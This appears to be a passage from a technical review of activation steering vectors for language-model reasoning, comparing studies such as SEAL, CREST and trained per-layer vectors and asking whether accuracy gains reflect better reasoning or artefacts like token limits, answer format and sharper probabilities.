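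SEAL also depends on the model already having the habit of writing long reflections. Ouyang and colleagues tried it on Qwen2.5-3B, which isn't trained to do this. Accuracy rose by 0.2 points on GSM8K and fell by 1.8 on MATH-500.

*Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* attempts to improve SEAL's vector. The researchers cut each run just before a passage with one of the keywords and let the model continue ten times. The model reflected or changed approach in at least eight of the ten continuations at only 36 of 541 places. They built the vector from those 36 places and removed directions associated with the question's content. The resulting vector raised accuracy from 60.8% to 78.4%, compared with 73.4% for SEAL in the same test. Both vectors cut the number of reflection words by nearly three-quarters, so suppressing those words more strongly doesn't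 explain the five-point difference.

An instruction to "use less reflection" raised accuracy to 67.2%, well below the best vector's result. A style request alone can therefore improve the score.

### Unfinished runs

These gains may come largely from runs that would otherwise have hit a token limit. *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author with SEAL, tested SEAL again with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The table compares SEAL's effect in three papers that used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and benchmark, MATH-500.

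| Test | Decoding | Unsteered (%) | With SEAL (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reliable Control-Point Selection*, limit of 1,024 tokens | Greedy | 18.2 | 42.6 | +24.4 |
| *Reliable Control-Point Selection*, limit of 4,096 tokens | Greedy | 60.8 | 73.4 | +12.6 |
| Chen and colleagues, main test | Greedy | 67.0 | 78.0 | +11.0 |
| Chen and colleagues, repeated with sampling | Sampling | 79.9 | 81.6 | +1.7 |
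| Zhang and colleagues, limit of 32,768 tokens | Sampling | 84.0 | 81.6 | −2.4 |

SEAL helps less when the unsteered model does better. This reflects the truncation problem described earlier, which is most severe at 1,024 tokens. Steering towards more reflection should therefore reduce accuracy, and it did, to as little as 3.8%. At the highest token limit, SEAL solved 12 fewer of the 500 problems than the unsteered model but used about a quarter fewer tokens.

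The comparison is imperfect because decoding changes along with the limit and the papers implement SEAL slightly differently. The effects of decoding and the limit are also related, because a run that loops under greedy decoding never finishes. But unfinished runs are the simplest explanation for most of the pattern, and the unsteered score of 84.0% is higher than any steered score in the other two papers.

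Zhang and colleagues propose a gentler method, CREST, which changes only attention heads whose activations distinguish reflection from ordinary steps. It removes the part of a head's activation $x$ that lies along the reflection direction $v$, which has length 1, and restores the original length:

$$x' = \lVert x \rVert\, \frac{x - (x \cdot v)\,v}{\lVert x - (x \cdot v)\,v \rVert}$$

With $v = (1, 0)$, an activation of (3, 4) becomes (0, 5). On MATH-500, CREST scored 84.8%, a gain of four problems, with 25% fewer tokens. On AMC 2023, it solved 36 of 40 problems, up from 29. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 20.0% to 30.0% in one of the paper's tables and from 17.0% to 20.3% in another, for the same model and method.

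### Shorter solutions and step-by-step solutions

Other style vectors are built to change length directly. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (Azizi, Potraghloo and Pedram, 2025) paired a model's own long solutions to 50 problems with concise ones by GPT-4o and took the difference in activations at the last token. For the 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled Qwen model, the vector cut the average length on MATH-500 from 3,984 tokens to 1,543, while accuracy went from 88.8% to 89.0%. On GSM8K it halved the length and accuracy stayed at 88.6%. Vectors built separately from the two datasets had nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92.

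In a later version of the work, Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) found the vector by optimising on 100 pairs and limited how far it could shift the model's output probabilities. They report up to 69.4% fewer tokens on five benchmarks with accuracy maintained. This saves computation, but it also means that much shorter solutions don't automatically score higher. The 2025 experiments sampled with a penalty on repeated words, which makes loops less likely, so there may have been few stuck runs for the vector to correct.

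In *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Large Language Models*, Zhang and Viteri (2024) built an earlier vector that pushed in roughly the opposite direction. They ran about 300 questions with a prompt to think step by step and again with a prompt to answer immediately, then took the difference between the average activations. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B scored 73.9% with a step-by-step prompt and 79.2% with the vector added once, while the model read the question. Adding the vector at every token gave 78.3%. For Mistral-7B, the prompt gave 50.7%, a single addition 51.4% and repeated addition 48.2%.

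Llama's gain of about five points is too large to be explained by chance alone, though a grid search over layers and strengths may have inflated it. The gain is larger than those from DenseSteer, and the vector was built from a contrast between two instructions, without labels for right and wrong. The results table compares the vector only with the step-by-step prompt and omits the plain unsteered score. Later, *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used steering to strengthen reasoning without training on long solutions, and *Learning to Ponder* built its vector from a similar pair of prompts.

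One of Zhang and Viteri's examples suggests that the effect can go beyond showing more work. In the problem, four schools each send a girls' team and a boys' team, with five players and a coach per team. The original and steered responses both showed their working. The original calculated six people per team, multiplied by four and answered 24, leaving out each school's second team. The steered response wrote out the sum of both teams before multiplying and got 48.

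### When a change of style improves the reasoning

A style vector can improve the reasoning itself, which is the best reply to the argument from style controls. Writing down a quantity is a matter of style, but it improves the solution if the model would otherwise lose track of that quantity. In an example published with *SEAL*, a model found the right answer several times but kept reflecting and ended with a wrong one. Stopping that run earlier would have prevented the error.

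Steering may fix a problem by making the model stop at a right answer it had already reached, or by helping it find a new one. Researchers could still distinguish these by checking, for each problem that steering fixes, whether the unsteered run reached the right answer somewhere in its text. If most did, the vector mainly helps the model stop at the right time.

SEAL's results on programming are stronger evidence for the reply. On LiveCodeBench, a set of 400 coding problems, it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 49.7% to 56.3% and QwQ-32B's from 76.2% to 82.8%. These are averages over three runs with sampling, so the weakness of greedy decoding can't explain them. Lowering the probability of reflection words gave scores of 53.8% and 81.5%, which suggests that less reflection helps on these problems. It remains unclear whether the models wrote better programs or just finished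 more of them.

Ouyang and colleagues offer another version of the reply, in which fewer steps leave fewer places for an error. But their rewrites kept all the original calculations. The results on shorter reasoning also don't fit a simple version of this idea. If errors were spread evenly over the text and every error were fatal, cutting a solution to 39% of its length should have raised accuracy from 88.8% to

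$$0.888^{0.39} \approx 95\%$$

Azizi and colleagues measured 89.0%. The vector probably either removed mostly repeated checks, which rarely introduce a fatal error, or removed some checks that would have caught one.

To settle the question, researchers would have to measure the error rate per operation, where an operation is a single calculation or inference however the text is laid out. Take the earlier example of 20 steps with a 2% error rate, and count each step as one operation. A vector could raise accuracy from 67% to 71% by removing three operations or by reducing the error rate to 1.7%:

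$$0.98^{17} \approx 0.983^{20} \approx 0.71$$

A test at equal length can tell the two apart. Researchers could give the steered and unsteered models the same half-finished, correct solution and check only the next operation each writes. Token limits, answer format and solution length would then have no effect on the comparison. The test wouldn't measure whether the vector helps a model choose a plan or escape a loop, so researchers would also need to test complete runs with a generous token limit.

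The measurement needs a lot of data because errors are rare. Even with about 15,500 checked operations from each model, a fall in the error rate from 2% to 1.7% would be statistically significant at the 5% level only about half the time. Checking that many operations by hand would be impractical, but a program can check most of the arithmetic in GSM8K solutions.

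## What a constant vector changes in the model's words and confidence

A steering vector adds the same numbers whatever the problem is, so it can't supply a different answer for each problem. Answers in the AIME competition, for example, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A vector that made the model favour "42" would help only on the rare problem whose answer is 42. If one vector raises accuracy on hundreds of problems with different answers, the model must still be working out each answer itself.

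This argument is weaker when a test has few possible answers. If the correct answer to 60% of the questions in a yes-or-no test is "yes", a model steered to always answer "yes" would score 60% without any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes steering models towards "yes" or "no" on such tasks. When steering led to a wrong answer, the model's written reasoning could contain made-up support for that answer or fail to lead to it. So even when a steered model writes a plausible solution, it may not have used that solution to reach its answer.

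Sinii and colleagues conclude that the unsteered model already has the necessary reasoning skills, but part of their argument is circular. They adopt the working assumption that a vector can only amplify features the network already contains, then treat their results as direct evidence for that view. A constant vector can't store the answers to individual problems, but it might induce a general procedure that the unsteered model never uses. One could test this by running the unsteered model 100 times on every problem that steering fixes. If it solves nearly all of them at least once, steering has only made existing solutions more common.

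### A fixed preference at the last layer

What a constant vector does is easiest to work out at the last layer. The model multiplies its final activation $h$ by a matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token, to get a score for every possible next token. Leaving aside a normalisation step just before this, adding $v$ gives

$$W_U(h + v) = W_U h + W_U v$$

The first term depends on the problem and the text so far. The second is the same list of numbers at every position in every solution. Call it $b$. The model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so the odds between any two tokens $i$ and $j$ change by a fixed factor:

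$$\frac{p'_i}{p'_j} = e^{\,b_i - b_j}\,\frac{p_i}{p_j}$$

If the vector raises the score of "To" by 2 and leaves the other scores alone, the odds of "To" grow by a factor of 7.4 at every position. A probability of 20% rises to 65%, but a probability of 0.1% rises to only 0.7%. The same increase in score can therefore have a large effect at the start of an answer, where "To" is a natural word, and almost none in the middle of a calculation.

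The same formula shows why such a vector can't correct arithmetic directly. If it makes "8" more likely relative to "9", it does so by the same factor on every problem, including those where 9 is right. It can help only indirectly, by changing the words the model writes before the calculation.

### How earlier layers respond to the problem

When researchers add the vector at an earlier layer, later layers can turn the same addition into different effects on different problems. A simple unit in a feed-forward network, for example, passes on a positive input and outputs zero for a negative one. If its input is −3 on one problem and −1 on another, and the vector adds 2 to both, the first output stays at 0 and the second rises from 0 to 1.

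Attention offers another route, because a vector can change how strongly one token attends to another. But if those attention weights stay the same, attention passes a constant addition along as a constant. An attention head outputs a weighted average of values from earlier tokens, with weights $a_t$ that sum to 1. Adding the same vector $s$ to every value $x_t$ gives

$$\sum_t a_t (x_t + s) = \sum_t a_t x_t + s$$

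*Small Vectors, Big Effects*, a follow-up to Sinii and colleagues' work, measured how much the shift caused by adding a vector at one layer varies between tokens in later layers. One layer later, each token's shift still pointed almost the same way as the average shift, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. For a vector added at the first layer of a Qwen model, the similarity fell to about 0.3 near the end of the network, where the effect depended heavily on the token and the text around it.

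### Which words the trained vectors favour

The researchers trained these vectors by reinforcement learning, as Sinii and colleagues had, instead of averaging over right and wrong runs. But they trained only one vector at a time, one for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with tokens sampled at temperature 1 or chosen greedily. The middle layer is layer 14 for Qwen and layer 9 for Llama, counting from zero.

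| Change to the model | Qwen: sampled (%) | Qwen: greedy (%) | Llama: sampled (%) | Llama: greedy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 24.8 | 11.7 | 21.5 |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4 | 38.7 | 14.7 | 21.6 |
| Vector at a middle layer | 40.0 | 43.3 | 24.7 | 25.5 |
| Training all weights | 43.8 | 46.0 | 26.4 | 28.4 |

The preference for opening words mentioned earlier comes from the last-layer vectors. In Qwen, the vector aligned most closely with the token "To". Across 1,000 problems, it raised that token's probability mostly at the first position. Adding "To" by hand raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. The rest may come from other word preferences.

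In Llama, the last-layer vector favoured "Step", but less clearly. Starting the answer with "Step" did better than the vector under greedy decoding, probably because the vector also acts on later tokens, where it isn't needed. Training on a different set of problems produced the same two opening words.

A vector added one layer earlier produced a larger gain than a last-layer vector. To find out why, the researchers inserted it at different points in the final layer. In Qwen, the vector kept more than half its gain when it skipped attention and went directly into the feed-forward network. When it skipped that network too, it did about as well as a last-layer vector. Much of the gain therefore came through the feed-forward network. Changes in attention weights contributed very little. In Llama, the vector kept about 70% of its gain when it skipped attention, and no single attention head accounted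 for the rest.

This earlier vector still made Qwen more likely to write "To", but it also made line breaks and Python comments more likely and replaced words such as "solution" with "calculations". The researchers suggest that words like "calculations" may keep the model from ending its answer too soon. If so, the change in wording could lead the model to do more of the necessary work.

### Vectors at every layer

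Sinii and colleagues trained a vector at every layer at once. The table gives percent accuracy on 500 problems from each benchmark, averaged over eight attempts, with training and test problems from the same source.

| Model | GSM8K: before | With vectors | All weights trained | MATH: before | With vectors | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 78.9 | 1.5 | 51.4 | 44.5 |
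| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 86.5 | 28.7 | 65.3 | 70.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 76.5 | 0.8 | 22.1 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 32.5 | 50.8 | 52.4 |

Constant vectors recovered most of the gain from full training in every row. The transfer from GSM8K to MATH described earlier for the instruction-tuned Llama also occurred in the base Llama-3.1-8B. With vectors trained on GSM8K, the base model scored 22.8% on MATH, slightly more than with vectors trained on MATH.

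Constant vectors don't always suffice. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 79.9% with vectors and 85.4% with LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the weights. A LoRA adjustment depends on the current activation, so unlike a constant vector, it can differ between problems at the point where it enters the model. The 5.5-point difference may be roughly how much accuracy a constant vector loses in this case by not adapting to the activation.

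### What carries over to correctness vectors

The argument about stored answers and the last-layer formula apply to any constant vector, however researchers obtained it. The preference for "To" and "Step" may not appear with a vector averaged from right and wrong runs. Reinforcement learning keeps changes that raise the score, while averaging keeps any difference between right and wrong runs, including those that don't affect the outcome.

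*Small Vectors, Big Effects* treats the accuracy reached with each trained vector as an upper limit on what adding a constant vector at that layer can achieve. The limit is rough because training may miss the best vector, but the trained last-layer vector raised Llama's accuracy by only 0.1 points under greedy decoding. If a constant correctness vector gained much more there, that would be a reason to check whether the answer format had changed.

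Correctness vectors usually act at middle layers, where the trained vectors produced the largest gains and are hardest to explain. Under greedy decoding, Qwen's middle-layer vector raised its score by 18.5 points, while adding "To" raised it by 10 to 11. It is not yet clear whether the remaining seven or more points come from better reasoning or from other changes in style.

Opening words also matter for vectors not trained on outcomes. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find features that differ between step-by-step and direct prompts. The researchers strengthened one feature in Llama-3.1-8B, only at the first generated token. In their example, the most likely opening tokens changed from answers such as "16" to the word "Let". Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 24.5% to 73.3%, close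 to the 79.3% achieved with a step-by-step prompt.

Over 200 problems, the feature was more active under step-by-step prompts than under direct ones, though the correlation was only 0.14. Among answers to the same type of prompt, its activity had almost no correlation with correctness (−0.02 and −0.06). So the feature could raise accuracy by nearly 50 points without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

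He et al. argue that the feature reflects reasoning rather than layout. A prompt that asked for words such as "First" and "Next" but forbade calculation activated it less than a direct prompt did. This makes it unlikely that the feature is simply a preference for those words. But the prompt also told the model to give its final answer directly, so the feature could still represent a decision to show working. When models were already working step by step, steering raised accuracy by 4.8 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.7 in Gemma-3-4B, but by less than 1.5 points in the other four models.

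### Sharper probabilities under sampling

Sharper probabilities can raise a sampled score, as described earlier, and the effect builds up over a long solution. Suppose a solution needs 20 choices, and at each one the model takes the right continuation 90% of the time and a fatal wrong one 10% of the time. Halving the temperature doubles the gaps between token scores, which squares the odds. Odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1, and the chance of a right answer becomes

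$$0.9^{20} \approx 12\% \quad\longrightarrow\quad \left(\tfrac{81}{82}\right)^{20} \approx 78\%$$

Greedy decoding would have solved the problem either way.

A constant vector can have a similar effect through the normalisation step left aside earlier. Suppose the final activation is (3, 4), the model divides it by its length, 5, and only the second number affects the token scores. After normalisation, that number is 0.8. Adding (−3, 0) changes the activation to (0, 4), which has length 4, so the second number becomes 1 after normalisation. Every gap between token scores grows by a quarter, as it would if the temperature were lowered from 1 to 0.8.

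The results for single-layer vectors suggest how much sharpening might matter. Switching from sampling to greedy decoding without any vector raised accuracy by 10.5 points in Qwen and 9.8 in Llama. The middle-layer vector raised Llama's accuracy by 13.0 points under sampling but only 4.0 under greedy decoding, so sharper probabilities may account for about two thirds of the gain under sampling. In Qwen, the vector added 25.7 points under sampling and 18.5 under greedy decoding, so most of the improvement must have another source.

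### Confidence measured directly

Few published trials of correctness vectors measure confidence. Højer and colleagues did measure entropy, which moved in different directions in different models. Measuring calibration would also be useful. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems and states an average confidence of 60%. If a vector raises accuracy to 62% and stated confidence to 80%, it has mainly made the model overconfident.

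Most of the available experiments steer confidence and then measure accuracy, not the other way around. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied three models with 32 billion parameters. Each time a model proposed an answer, the researchers asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They took the difference between the mean activations for high and low ratings and added it during new runs.

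Steering a model towards confidence once, after it proposed an answer, lowered the probability that its next word would begin a recheck, such as "Wait", by 22 to 34 percentage points. In a separate test, weak steering throughout the run shortened solutions by 8% to 20% but lowered average accuracy in all three models by 0.4 to 2.3 points. When steering began only after the model had written 5,000 tokens, solutions were 3% to 10% shorter and accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +0.4 points. Cheng and colleagues suggest that early confidence can make a model skip a useful reconsideration.

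Less rechecking usually changes little because the model proposed only one distinct answer in 84% to 89% of unsteered runs, though it often repeated that answer several times. Stopping these runs after the first proposal would not change the answer. A vector that affected only when the model stopped could therefore change the outcome of at most about one run in six, apart from runs that hit the token limit. A correctness vector that fixes many runs outside these two groups must be changing something else.

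Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared directions for accuracy and stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe weights for the two were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. But the similarity between the differences in means reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and −0.63 when it also solved the problem in the same response. Correctness vectors are usually differences in means, so we can't assume that they leave stated confidence unchanged. In the combined task, the more strongly the researchers steered stated confidence, the more accuracy fell.

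Miao and Ungar improved calibration without changing any solution. The model stated its confidence in a separate response, and steering moved that confidence towards a probe's estimate of how often the model would solve the mathematics problem. For Mistral-7B, the calibration error fell from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points. Better calibration is therefore not evidence of better reasoning unless the answers also improve.

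Steering towards confidence can sometimes improve a model's answers. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) reports a gain of 2.6 points over greedy decoding for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on four sets of questions. Uniform sharpening can't explain this gain. The method worked best where the model was least confident, and the paper warns that it may reinforce mistakes the model already makes confidently.

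Lower entropy is also ambiguous, because a correctness vector that reduces it may simply be making the model write fewer passages in which it reconsiders its work. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) describes vectors chosen because they lower the entropy of the model's output, and these vectors partly overlapped with directions for reflection and backtracking.

For multiple-choice questions, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) controls for correctness by building one of its confidence vectors from correct answers only, contrasting the 100 most confident with the 100 least confident. The researchers used this vector to study when a model commits to an answer and when it abstains. The same method could produce a vector from confident and hesitant reasoning runs that all end correctly. If that vector raised accuracy as much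 as a correctness vector, confidence would be enough to explain the gain.

### Unreadable and unfinished answers

A score depends on whether the grader can find an answer as well as on whether the answer is right:

$$\text{accuracy} = P(\text{readable}) \times P(\text{right} \mid \text{readable})$$

A vector that only improved the format would raise the share of answers the grader can read. In Sinii and colleagues' trial, steering raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's GSM8K score from 66.0% to 87.2%. Format alone could explain that rise only if the grader couldn't read about a quarter of the unsteered answers, assuming 87.2% of them were actually right. The reported scores don't separate unreadable answers from wrong ones, so the share the grader couldn't read is unknown.

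In a test from *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, steering vectors improved accuracy with one prompt template but not with another. The researchers took vectors trained on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and added them to the instruction-tuned version. When the template asked for reasoning and an answer in separate tagged blocks, as in the vectors' training, average accuracy rose from 3.3% to 17.0%. When it asked the model to reason step by step and put its answer in a box, accuracy was 11.8% without the vectors and 11.7% with them. The vectors seem to have helped the model cope with the first template, either by making its answers readable or by getting it to work through the problem.

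Re-grading the answers would help show whether gains come from format, but few steering studies do it. Dutta and colleagues come closest with an extra check for missed answers, which makes format an unlikely explanation for their large gains. In ChainSearch, Nwadike and colleagues measured readability separately and found no consistent change under steering.

Token limits can distort the comparison even when the grader works well. In He and colleagues' feature-steering study, Qwen3-4B with a step-by-step prompt scored 18.8% on GPQA, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions on which random guessing would score 25%. Its solutions averaged 510 tokens with a standard deviation of 12, which suggests that a limit of about 512 tokens cut off nearly all of them. He and colleagues instead suggest that GPQA doesn't depend strongly on multi-step reasoning. But a version of Llama-3.1-8B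 trained on R1's solutions averaged more than 3,500 tokens per question, and the step-by-step prompt raised its accuracy from 34.3% to 42.9%.

The same problem probably affects He and colleagues' GSM8K comparison. Qwen3-4B scored 60.0% with steering and a direct prompt, and 61.1% with a step-by-step prompt. The step-by-step solutions averaged 421 tokens and the steered ones 141, so the limit would have cut off far more of the step-by-step solutions. Dutta and colleagues got 92.3% from Qwen3-4B with their own step-by-step prompt. With a higher limit, He and colleagues' step-by-step prompt would probably have scored well above steering.
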